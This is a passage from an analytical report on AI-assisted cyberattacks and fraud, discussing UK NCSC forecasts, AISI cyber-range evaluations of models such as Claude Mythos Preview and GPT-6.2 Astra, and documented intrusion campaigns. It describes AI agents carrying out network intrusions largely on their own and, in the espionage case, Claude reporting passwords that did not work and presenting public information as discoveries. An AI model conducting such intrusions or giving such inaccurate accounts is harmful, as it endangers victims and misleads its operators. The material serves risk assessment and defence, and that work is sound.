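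The center also expected more attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The time between a flaw's announcement and its first use in an attack had already fallen to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Only a third of British businesses have a policy of updating within 14 days, and even that may be too slow. Outsiders can't fully check the forecast, because it rests partly on classified intelligence.

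The center reached similar conclusions in its later assessments. In November 2026, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) said AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. According to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026), the center's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a point close to Murphy and Stone's argument: "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap." NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) advised that the fundamentals of security were still the best way to repel many of the ready-made attacks in circulation, and the center did not think small firms needed exotic defenses.

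Murphy and Stone agree that AI can help with these fundamentals. It could keep an accurate list of a company's software, which might have revealed the application that Equifax missed, and it could recognize suspicious activity on a network. But every company's network is different, and adapting these tools to each one takes money and staff. If a wave of attacks led thousands of firms to look for security experts at once, there might not be enough to hire.

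Firms may also have too little reason to improve their defenses. When criminals steal customer records, much of the harm falls on the customers, and the company rarely has to pay for it. Spending little on security can therefore make sense for the firm even when it is bad for everyone else.

### What could still hold attackers back

Breaking in doesn't by itself make a criminal money. Herley pointed out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on before that happens. This kind of theft was limited by the supply of accomplices, not of stolen passwords. Even a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. Cheaper intrusions do little for criminals who already have more stolen passwords than they can exploit.

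This obstacle is smaller when the victim is an organization. Ransomware gangs don't need to find a buyer for stolen files because they sell them back to the victim. Good backups reduce what the gangs can charge, and 74% of British businesses keep backups in the cloud. Low returns presumably discourage many attacks, but they don't limit the damage from those that go ahead, as with WannaCry.

The risk of arrest also deters some attackers. Murphy and Stone explain that investigators identify hackers partly by their habits, such as reusing code or working at certain hours, and that extradition treaties let American prosecutors reach some of them abroad. AI could remove many of these clues by writing new code and working around the clock. But criminals who use a model through its developer's service leave records with that developer, unlike those who run a downloaded model.

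Some attackers may hold back to avoid provoking a government. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline set off panic buying of gasoline across the American South, the alleged attackers said they had not intended to cause such disruption. Murphy and Stone doubt that restraint will prevent many future attacks, because it becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and attackers can't predict how much damage they will do. Even if restraint lasts, it probably protects pipelines better than small businesses such as dental practices, because a gang that wants to avoid attention has a reason to choose many small victims over one important one.

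Protection from suppliers may do more for small firms than any of this. Cloud companies can install fixes on their own machines without waiting for customers to act, so a firm that moves its email and files to a well-run service gets some of the defenses of a leading-edge organization. About 48% of British businesses also have an outside security provider, and the share is higher among small businesses (64%) and medium ones (70%). Protection of this kind resembles Varian's best-shot case, in which the strongest defender's efforts protect everyone else.

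The protection small firms get from their suppliers has gaps. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software discovered in 2014, had a simple fix. Web browser users could update quickly, but owners of some industrial and network equipment had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to adapt and test the fix. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, they never got it. A supplier with weak security can also make its customers less safe, and only 15% of British businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers. A small firm's security therefore depends partly on companies it doesn't control, and a realistic test of an attack on the firm would have to include their protections as well as its own.

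## How cyber tests set the strength of the target

Few cyber tests include the defenses of the target's suppliers, and many leave out even the target's own. Test designers have given targets anything from no protection to an AI program that watches the network and tries to remove the intruder.

### Puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, no defender monitors the target. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of these puzzles, along with limited realism and complexity.

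Leading models now solve most of the puzzles used in cyber tests. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025. But a puzzle tests one skill at a time, and AISI pointed out that a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

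Puzzles can also show how much expertise an attacker still needs. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused puzzles from an earlier trial at RAND, a research organization. In that trial, people had eight hours and could ask the chatbots of August 2025 for help. Almost nobody solved the harder puzzles, and the chatbots gave no statistically significant uplift. The researchers gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run programs by itself, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved every puzzle, taking less than an hour on each and costing less than $20 in total.

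The instructions required no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a program got stuck. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now do the same. That is a reasonable inference, but they ran the tool themselves, so they did not measure how many novices would manage it. They also thought it reasonable to assume that novices would very soon be able to break into many unpatched systems. The puzzles support the claim about skill, but they can't measure how many unpatched systems an attacker could reach or how often somebody would notice the attack.

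It is fairly reassuring when a model fails an easy puzzle, because the puzzle has no defenses that could explain the failure, so the model probably lacks the skill. A criminal might still use the model to write a convincing email to an employee, which takes a different skill.

### Networks with planted weaknesses and no defenders

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The designers planted a route through the network. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether a model could get in from outside.

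In the April evaluation, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself, once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The test range had no active defenders and none of the usual defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

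All ten attempts were on one invented network, whose designers had included a complete route to the end, so three successes do not mean that 30% of small firms would be taken over. A real firm might have no such route, or several easier ones. The number of complete takeovers may also understate the danger, since a thief could find something worth stealing well before step 32.

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment. The failure revealed little about its ability to attack such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, which no model had done before, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

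A score applies to one version of a model, and the model's name alone may not identify that version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some early benchmark results came from a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. Readers who compared those results with later ones could easily have thought the testers disagreed.

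Failures also become outdated because models improve quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could do with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Ten attempts are too few to rule out a low but dangerous success rate. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all ten. Yet an attacker who used it once against each of 5,000 similar targets could expect about 50 successes.

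Cheap models make many attempts affordable. AISI's tests allowed 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt at a range. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that this cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being downloadable Chinese models. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. That would help only if DeepSeek had some chance of success, but even quite a small chance could be worth paying for if the victim never notices failures.

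### Networks with automatic defenses

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to be much more secure. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network followed many standard defensive practices. The designers did not plant a way through it, so any route the models found was one the designers had missed.

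OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts in November 2026. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 attempts that it finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. AISI had spent five months on the range and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

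These results show that good practice alone does not keep out the best models. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to respond to an attack, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Tests on this range therefore can't show whether the models could escape notice, keep their access or do damage while people tried to stop them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but AISI said they effectively began with a foothold. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

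AISI also switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies to the public product, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which makes the range harder to compare with a real firm. A small network gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search. Zero Energy also has no employees who might open a dangerous attachment, which is a weakness in real firms.

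All 23 successes were also on the same network. If the designers overlooked one serious weakness, a capable model might find it every time. The successes are strong evidence that both Astra models can reliably defeat this network, but weaker evidence about how many other well-run networks they could defeat.

A third OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. In AISI's earlier tests, the same model had nearly completed The Last Ones, which showed that it could carry out most of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Someone who saw only the Zero Energy result might have underestimated the threat from the model. This is probably the clearest published example of why a model's failure against a strong target does not show that weak targets are safe.

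*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) mixes levels of defense within one benchmark. It combines 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications with eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines. Only 43 of the machines are part of a planned attack route, so the models have to work out which ones matter. Some networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake systems that reveal an intruder who touches them. In a few networks, an AI defender reacts to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins.

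The researchers tested six models, each with a tool that let it run commands. They gave each model three attempts and averaged the results:

| Model and tool | Web weaknesses exploited | Internal network tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% |
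| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3% when it was given hints about where the weaknesses were. Without hints, it completed 43.9% of the network tasks in at least one of its three attempts. That 43.9% is more relevant to a target that ignores failed attacks, while the average across attempts is more relevant when an attacker gets only one chance. The figures for Opus 4.7 exclude 12 runs in which it refused to continue for safety reasons.

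When antivirus software deleted their files, the models sometimes adapted and regained access. They also repeatedly set off the honeypots and left warnings in the records that a defender could have read. An organization where somebody reads those warnings might have stopped the same attack early. The overall scores combine results from networks with and without such defenses, so they don't show how much the defenses helped.

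The time limit probably lowered the scores as well. Liu and colleagues allowed two hours for each task, while a criminal attacking an unmonitored firm can let a model run all weekend. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit there would have turned all 12 of its successes into failures.

### What commercial security software does to a test

Many companies use endpoint detection and response software, which looks for suspicious behavior on laptops and servers and can cut a machine off from the network. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a test around one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR, on a network of eight machines. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated program that the researchers' employer sells to companies for testing their own security. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B,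 chose Defender's security settings. Prinos and Brush considered the lessons about testing more important than the models' scores.

In the early trials, alerts from previous attacks built up until Microsoft's software classed the machines as high risk. The software then locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacker's actions so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no results. The researchers had to clear the old alerts before each new attack.

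Leftovers from earlier attempts can also help the attacker. In the RAND study, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Testers therefore need to reset the target to compare models fairly. Real targets aren't reset this way, so a company that was attacked yesterday may be more alert today, or it may still have an opening that it hasn't found.

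Having this kind of software doesn't guarantee that a target is well defended. Prinos and Brush cite research in which the detection rules of three products covered only about half of a standard list of attack techniques. In another study they cite, most of 11 commercial products neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks that researchers tried. A range with one of the weaker products, or a good one that is badly configured, could sound well defended when described but be fairly easy to attack.

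### Networks with active defenders

Running the same attack with and without defenses gives the most direct evidence of how much they change a score. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, with AI programs as both attacker and defender. The attacker explored a network and tried to take it over. In some runs, a defender strengthened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them.

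Without defenders, the attacker succeeded against 41% to 100% of the targets, depending on the network. With defenders, it succeeded against 0% to 55%. On two simulated networks, of 6 and 30 machines, it went from capturing every flag to capturing none against the most effective defensive arrangement. On a military network, it went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. A company network was harder to protect. There, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines it took by 45%.

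The quality of the defender mattered as much as its presence. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the reduction on the company network. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the intruder there ten times faster, but it did not change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. An organization that detects an attack but responds badly might do no better than one that never detects it.

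These experiments are strong evidence that a capability score depends on the target's defenses, but they are a poor guide to how many real attacks would fail. In one arrangement, a single defender had full control of every machine on the network, which few security teams could match overnight. The sessions on the two simulated networks lasted an hour, and an attacker who captures nothing in an hour might succeed within a week.

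Few real targets have AI defenders of this kind. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported an NCSC official's warning that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. For now, a range with a strong AI defender probably represents a small and unusually well-protected group of targets.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in using AI on both sides because the defender improves along with the attacker as models improve, which keeps the range difficult. But this also makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose an attacker succeeds 20% of the time both this year and next, against a defender that uses the latest model each time. The attacker may have become far more dangerous to every firm without such a defender, and the score would not show it. Testers could detect this change by also running each new attacker against an old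 defender and against no defender.

### How a tester could sample real defenses

No single range can represent all targets, but several could. A tester could build networks at different levels of defense, measure a model's success at each level, and weight the results by how common each level is. Here is an invented example:

| Level of defense | Share of real targets | Model's success rate | Share of all targets that would fall |
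|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Ordinary | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Hardened | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All targets | 100% | | 36% |

A tester who used only the hardened networks would report 0%, and one who used only the weak networks would report 60%. Weighting also solves much of the problem of scores becoming outdated as defenses change. If the weak share fell to 30% and the ordinary share rose to 60%, the weighted figure would fall to 27%, and nobody would have to rerun the tests. The networks and the scores for each level would stay the same, so results for different models would remain comparable.

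Each level would need several networks, because repeated attempts on one network don't measure how much networks differ. Building the networks would cost much more than running the models, at least if each network takes as long to build as Zero Energy did. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would come to about $17,000.

Copies of real systems might be cheaper and more realistic than targets designed for a test. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for mistakes in its security settings. The models helped find several problems, including one that let malicious users impersonate others. Testers could ask many other organizations to allow similar tests, but those that volunteered would probably be better defended than average, since a firm with no security staff is unlikely to have a test copy of its network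 or the time to arrange the study. Testers would need to recruit poorly defended firms deliberately, and perhaps pay them.

The weights are harder to obtain than the scores. In the British survey, 34% of businesses had a policy of prompt updates and 47% required two-factor login, but these figures don't show how many had both. If every firm with an update policy also required two-factor login, 53% of businesses would have neither protection. If no firm had both, only 19% would have neither. To build a typical weak target, a tester has to know which protections are missing together, and that requires individual firms' answers rather than national totals.

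Even those answers would describe policies better than practice, as the Equifax breach showed. For commercial security software, testers would need to know how customers have set it up. Prinos and Brush note that Microsoft's product has more than 100 basic settings. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be more than 10^30 possible combinations, so testers can't try them all and need to know which ones are common. They can't rely on the factory settings instead, because Microsoft advises customers to adjust the settings to their own business over at least a month. Testers also have to choose which products to test, and even the six market leaders together have only about 58% of the business market.

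Human behavior is probably the largest gap. In a four-year study that Prinos and Brush cite, security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, related to real attacks. A simulated defender that reads every alert would be much more attentive than most of these teams. To imitate them, testers would need records of how often staff miss a real alert and how long they take to act on one. Security providers may have these records, but they have commercial and legal reasons not to share them.

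Testers can start without perfect data because the most common weaknesses are well known. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited in a recent wave of AI-assisted attacks. A few ranges with late updates, reused passwords and unread alerts would represent many firms better than Zero Energy does.

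The right sample also depends on the question. A random sample of firms would show how many would be breached if attackers chose their victims at random. But attackers don't choose at random, so an estimate of harm also needs the other factors in the risk calculation. The number of attempts has to come from records of attacks rather than surveys of defenses, and those records must include failed attacks, which victims are much less likely to notice or report.

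## Which targets fell in recorded AI-assisted intrusions

In early 2026, a criminal who was using AI to break into companies kept attack plans, notes on failed attempts and stolen passwords on a server that anyone could open. Staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, found it during routine monitoring. Most failed attacks leave no public record, but AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the targets that resisted as well as the ones that were breached.

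### The FortiGate campaign

FortiGate firewalls control the traffic between an organization's network and the internet. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. Their owners had exposed the management interfaces to the internet with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

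AWS judged that the attacker was a Russian-speaking person or small group with low-to-medium technical skill who probably wanted money. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services for planning, programming and advice during break-ins. AWS believed work on this scale would once have taken a much larger and more skilled team.

Cybersecurity Dive noted that the only apparent link between the victims was that each had a FortiGate firewall that outsiders could reach. Herley argues that most people escape attack because criminals can't tell which of them would be profitable. This attacker seems to have avoided that problem by breaking in wherever it was easy and finding out afterwards what was there.

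At several organizations, the attacker stole the complete database of staff accounts and passwords. The attacker also targeted backup systems, which intruders often do before deploying ransomware. AWS did not report that any ransomware followed or estimate losses, so the number of compromised firewalls is a poor guide to the harm.

Well-maintained systems did much better. The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, and recorded repeated failures against victims who had installed fixes or closed off services. After entering one organization, the attacker admitted in the notes that its key systems were "well-protected." The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan. When targets were hardened, the attacker moved on to weaker ones.

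This case is probably the best single piece of evidence that defenses affect who gets hurt, because the attacker and the AI services stayed much the same while the defenses varied. It is less useful for estimating the chance of success, since AWS did not say how many firewalls the attacker tried. The count of 600 firewalls also doesn't give the number of victims. Some organizations lost several firewalls, and some firewalls apparently belonged to companies that manage networks for others, whose customers may have been victims too.

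It is also hard to judge how much AI helped the attacker. Criminals were running programs that try common passwords on thousands of machines long before language models existed, so AI may have added less to the 600 break-ins than to what the attacker did once inside. AWS had no similar attacker without AI for comparison.

### A state-backed group and its chosen targets

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its model Claude to attack roughly 30 organizations, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

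The group was collecting intelligence from particular organizations, so breaking into an unrelated firm with weak defenses would not have helped it. Organizations like these usually have better defenses than small firms, and the low success rate fits that. But Anthropic did not describe any victim's defenses, and the few that were breached may have been the worst defended of the 30. Anthropic also spent ten days investigating the campaign and banning accounts, which may have kept some attacks from succeeding.

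The group's skill mattered mostly in how it organized the work. It was well funded and built its own system for directing many copies of Claude at once, but the hacking software it used was overwhelmingly free and widely available. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the group had to check its results carefully. A novice might not have known what to check, although newer models may need less supervision.

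If five organizations fell, each breach would have to do about 120 times as much harm as the average FortiGate breach for the two campaigns to be equally harmful. That is quite possible, since one group of victims includes government agencies and the other includes anyone with a weak password. The two campaigns suggest that weakly defended targets fall in greater numbers, but don't show whether those targets suffer most of the harm.

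### Weak systems inside strong organizations

On September 25, 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using AI agents to attack shopping websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The AI cost roughly $5,000, or about $4 per attempt and $50 per success, and a successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours.

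The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere, the engine manufacturer Cummins and the appliance company SharkNinja, which can all afford good security. But SharkNinja said the intruders reached only a standalone site with product support information, and Cummins said an outside vendor ran its affected site. Deere found no indication that anyone had seen sensitive information. Even a large company with good protections overall can easily neglect a few of its many systems.

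The FBI gave a similar warning about ARTEX, a program that lets a language model carry out an intrusion with little supervision. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that both criminals and state-backed hackers use it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes it as especially effective against peripheral systems, such as supplier portals and old services, which get less attention than a company's main systems.

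Some of the attacks on these systems took skill. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who discovered the shopping-site campaign, was impressed by some of the agents' work. In one case, they found no weakness in a large company's main application, then spent hours finding and exploiting a subtle one in a less prominent system. They attacked this neglected system with the kind of skill usually associated with attacks on hardened ones, at a price that used to buy only crude attacks. More sophisticated models can therefore increase the danger to weakly defended targets as well as to banks and government agencies.

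Suppliers can be another weak point. In October 2026, a group aligned with the Chinese state spent four days trying to log in to 327 accounts at eight organizations. It failed more than 151,000 times and never got in (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). The next day, the group turned to ConnectWise, a company whose service backs up other firms' data, and used it to get into customers' systems. The login defenses that protected the eight organizations would not necessarily protect a firm whose supplier already has access to its data.

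Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, and Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describe other cases from the same period. The table combines some of theirs with two from the FBI and Claims Journal:

| Targets | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Theft of about 67,000 people's personal information | FBI |
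| 25 companies | Theft of at least 600,000 credit card records | Claims Journal |
| Users of OpenCode, an AI coding platform | Harm to 1.4% of users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700 | Forlini |
| At least 19 organizations, in August and September | 25 operations against them | Sabin |
| More than 200 organizations, over 11 days in October | Attacks by one group | Sabin |

The last two rows count attacks, some of which may have failed. The South Korean case suggests that AI-assisted criminals can reach more than small firms, since financial institutions are rarely the least protected organizations in a country. But without details of the institutions' defenses, we can't tell whether the thieves overcame strong protections or found a neglected system, as the shopping-site agents did.

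These cases are also relevant to Murphy and Stone's argument that many weakly defended organizations escaped attack only because attacks were expensive. In *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, Burke (2026) quotes Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that sells a management platform for Microsoft accounts, as saying that firms managing other companies' computers could once make mistakes and "still get by on luck." This is one person's impression, and his company sells a remedy, but it fits Murphy and Stone's argument.

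### What defenders changed

Some intrusions with ARTEX took less than three hours from the choice of a target to high-level access, according to the FBI. The attacks are noisy, so security software may well raise an alert, but that helps little if staff don't read it until the next morning. The FBI also recorded cases in which security software blocked attempts to reach a network's most important servers. In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) advised organizations to have their systems automatically cut off stolen accounts and isolate affected machines, and to have people review the incident afterwards.

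AI can also help defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reports that the company fended off the attack with help from a downloadable Chinese model, after a closed model had refused to assist.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that companies that help victims recover were stretched to capacity worldwide and that some were turning cases away. Victims lose more in each successful attack when they have to wait longer for help, and the shortage probably hurts firms with no security staff of their own the most. Recovery can also affect customers whom the intruders never reached. ConnectWise, for example, shut down services on a Saturday and only began to restore them the following Wednesday.

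### What incident reports leave out

The two campaigns documented in the most detail became public because the attackers were careless. The FortiGate attacker left files in the open, and Fagerland could watch the shopping-site hacker because that person had accidentally exposed the AI agents' controls. Attackers who hide their work are missing from these accounts, and they are probably more likely to attack hardened targets. The public record may therefore exaggerate how much of the danger comes from low-skilled attackers and weak targets.

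The record may also understate the harm to weak targets. A firm with no security staff can miss an intrusion, and journalists are more likely to write about Deere than about a local shop. This bias works in the opposite direction from the one above, and nobody has good evidence about which is larger.

Most of the accounts come from companies that sell AI, cloud computing or security products and choose what to disclose. Anthropic could see only what the espionage group did with Claude, and used its report to argue that defenders need models like Claude too. Its findings could be entirely accurate, but outsiders can't check them without the victims' names. Government notices can be just as hard to check. The FBI named no victims in December and gave no count of incidents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

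In November, the FBI wrote that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. A copy of the same alert, published six days later in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says "attempted sign-ins" instead. Microsoft, which investigated the attack, did not say how many customers were compromised, and it warned that a successful login did not necessarily mean the attackers had stolen anything. Anyone who counts 2,250 breaches when calculating risk could therefore be including failed attempts.

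The number of attackers is also hard to determine. The FBI's alert cited research that found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup reported 8,427 between June and late November, but some of those belonged to researchers and to security teams testing their own networks. Neither figure would include attackers who kept their control panels private.

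Investigators often have to infer AI's contribution. AWS inferred some of it from the style of the FortiGate attacker's code, in which comments repeated the names of functions. The attacker's AI-written plans were stronger evidence. In other cases, the only evidence is timing. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that officials did not link any of a run of outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, large banks and the Federal Aviation Administration to AI or to cyberattacks.

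That same month, hackers put malicious code on the websites of about 178 organizations in less than a day by attacking a single supplier, and Sabin found no sign that they had used AI. A large number of victims therefore doesn't by itself show that AI made an attacker more capable, because one weak supplier can expose them all to an attacker with ordinary tools.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reviewed 750 incidents and concluded that basic failings such as weak logins and badly configured systems explained them more than AI did, according to longform.social. This agrees with AWS's findings, but a review of breached organizations can't show how much those failings raise the risk without knowing how common they are among organizations that weren't breached. Such failings are probably very common there, since far more British businesses lack two-factor login than report any cybercrime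 other than phishing.

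## Fraud and the defenses of people and payment systems

Many criminals can persuade people to send them money without ever breaking into a computer. Fraud is therefore a good test of the claim that crude attacks on weakly defended targets can do more harm than sophisticated attacks on hardened ones. A message costs almost nothing to send, so a scammer who contacts a million people can profit even if only a few hundred respond.

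Fraud defenses depend partly on the victim and partly on the companies that carry the messages and the money. Suppose a stranger emails a retired teacher about an investment. Her email provider may filter out the message, or she may not believe it. If she tries to pay, her bank may notice something odd and refuse the payment, or delay it while someone calls her. After the money has gone, the bank that received it may still be able to freeze and return some of it. A reimbursement rule may then require the banks to repay the rest. Reimbursement leaves the criminal with that money but moves the loss from the teacher to the banks, which gives them a reason to stop the next fraud.

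### Losses by type and age

Americans told the FBI they lost $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion, or 85%. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about 453,000 fraud complaints, so the average loss was about $39,000 per complaint.

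The most common frauds don't cause the largest losses. Phishing and similar impersonation led to 191,561 complaints, more than any other category. Investment scams led to only 72,984, but *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report* attributes nearly 49% of scam losses to them, or roughly $119,000 per complaint. These scams require little technical skill, but many take weeks of conversation.

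British figures follow the same pattern. Criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from a trade association for banks and payment firms. About £703 million of this was unauthorized fraud, in which the criminal uses somebody's card or account without permission, and the average loss was only £184. The other £576 million was authorized fraud, in which the criminal tricks the victim into making the payment:

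| Type of authorized fraud | Cases | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods or services that never arrive | 175,809 | £118.1 million | £670 |
| Fake investments | 14,893 | £221.5 million | £14,900 |
| Fake romances | 6,335 | £39.2 million | £6,200 |
| Advance fees for a prize, loan or similar | 24,080 | £58.4 million | £2,400 |
| Payments meant for somebody else, such as a solicitor | 26,953 | £139.3 million | £5,200 |

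Older people lose the most. Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,000 complaints in 2025 and lost $7.75 billion, about 37% of the total, according to CyberScoop. People in their 30s and 40s lost $4.6 billion, AARP reports. The older group lost about $39,000 per complaint, compared with about $16,000 for all other complaints. This doesn't prove that older people are easier to deceive, because they may just have more savings to lose in each fraud.

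Losses among the over-60s rose by about 60% in a year. The FBI's announcement gave the increase as 37%, but that figure matches the rise in complaints. Older Americans' reports to the Federal Trade Commission of impersonation scams with high losses had already more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024 (Heiding and Lermen, 2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*).

It is unclear how much of this harm AI caused. The FBI's 2025 report was its first to give separate figures for AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

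The true share of frauds that involve AI is probably much higher, because victims often can't tell whether AI was used. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in organized romance scams in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to take part. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate and polish messages. But many of those scams might have succeeded without it, so even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud would overstate the harm that AI added.

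### How often people are deceived

Experiments provide better evidence of uplift than complaints do, because researchers can compare messages written with and without AI. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, sent test emails to 112 people. Between 19% and 28% clicked a link in an ordinary phishing email. The figure was 30% to 44% for emails written by GPT-4, and 69% to 79% for emails people wrote using a set of rules about persuasion.

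A year later, AI matched human experts at spear phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found that 54% of people clicked on emails that AI wrote without help, the same rate as for experts' emails, compared with 12% for a control email. The better messages made similar people more than four times as likely to click. These are old models, but the results still suggest that risk depends on the quality of the attack as well as the target's defenses.

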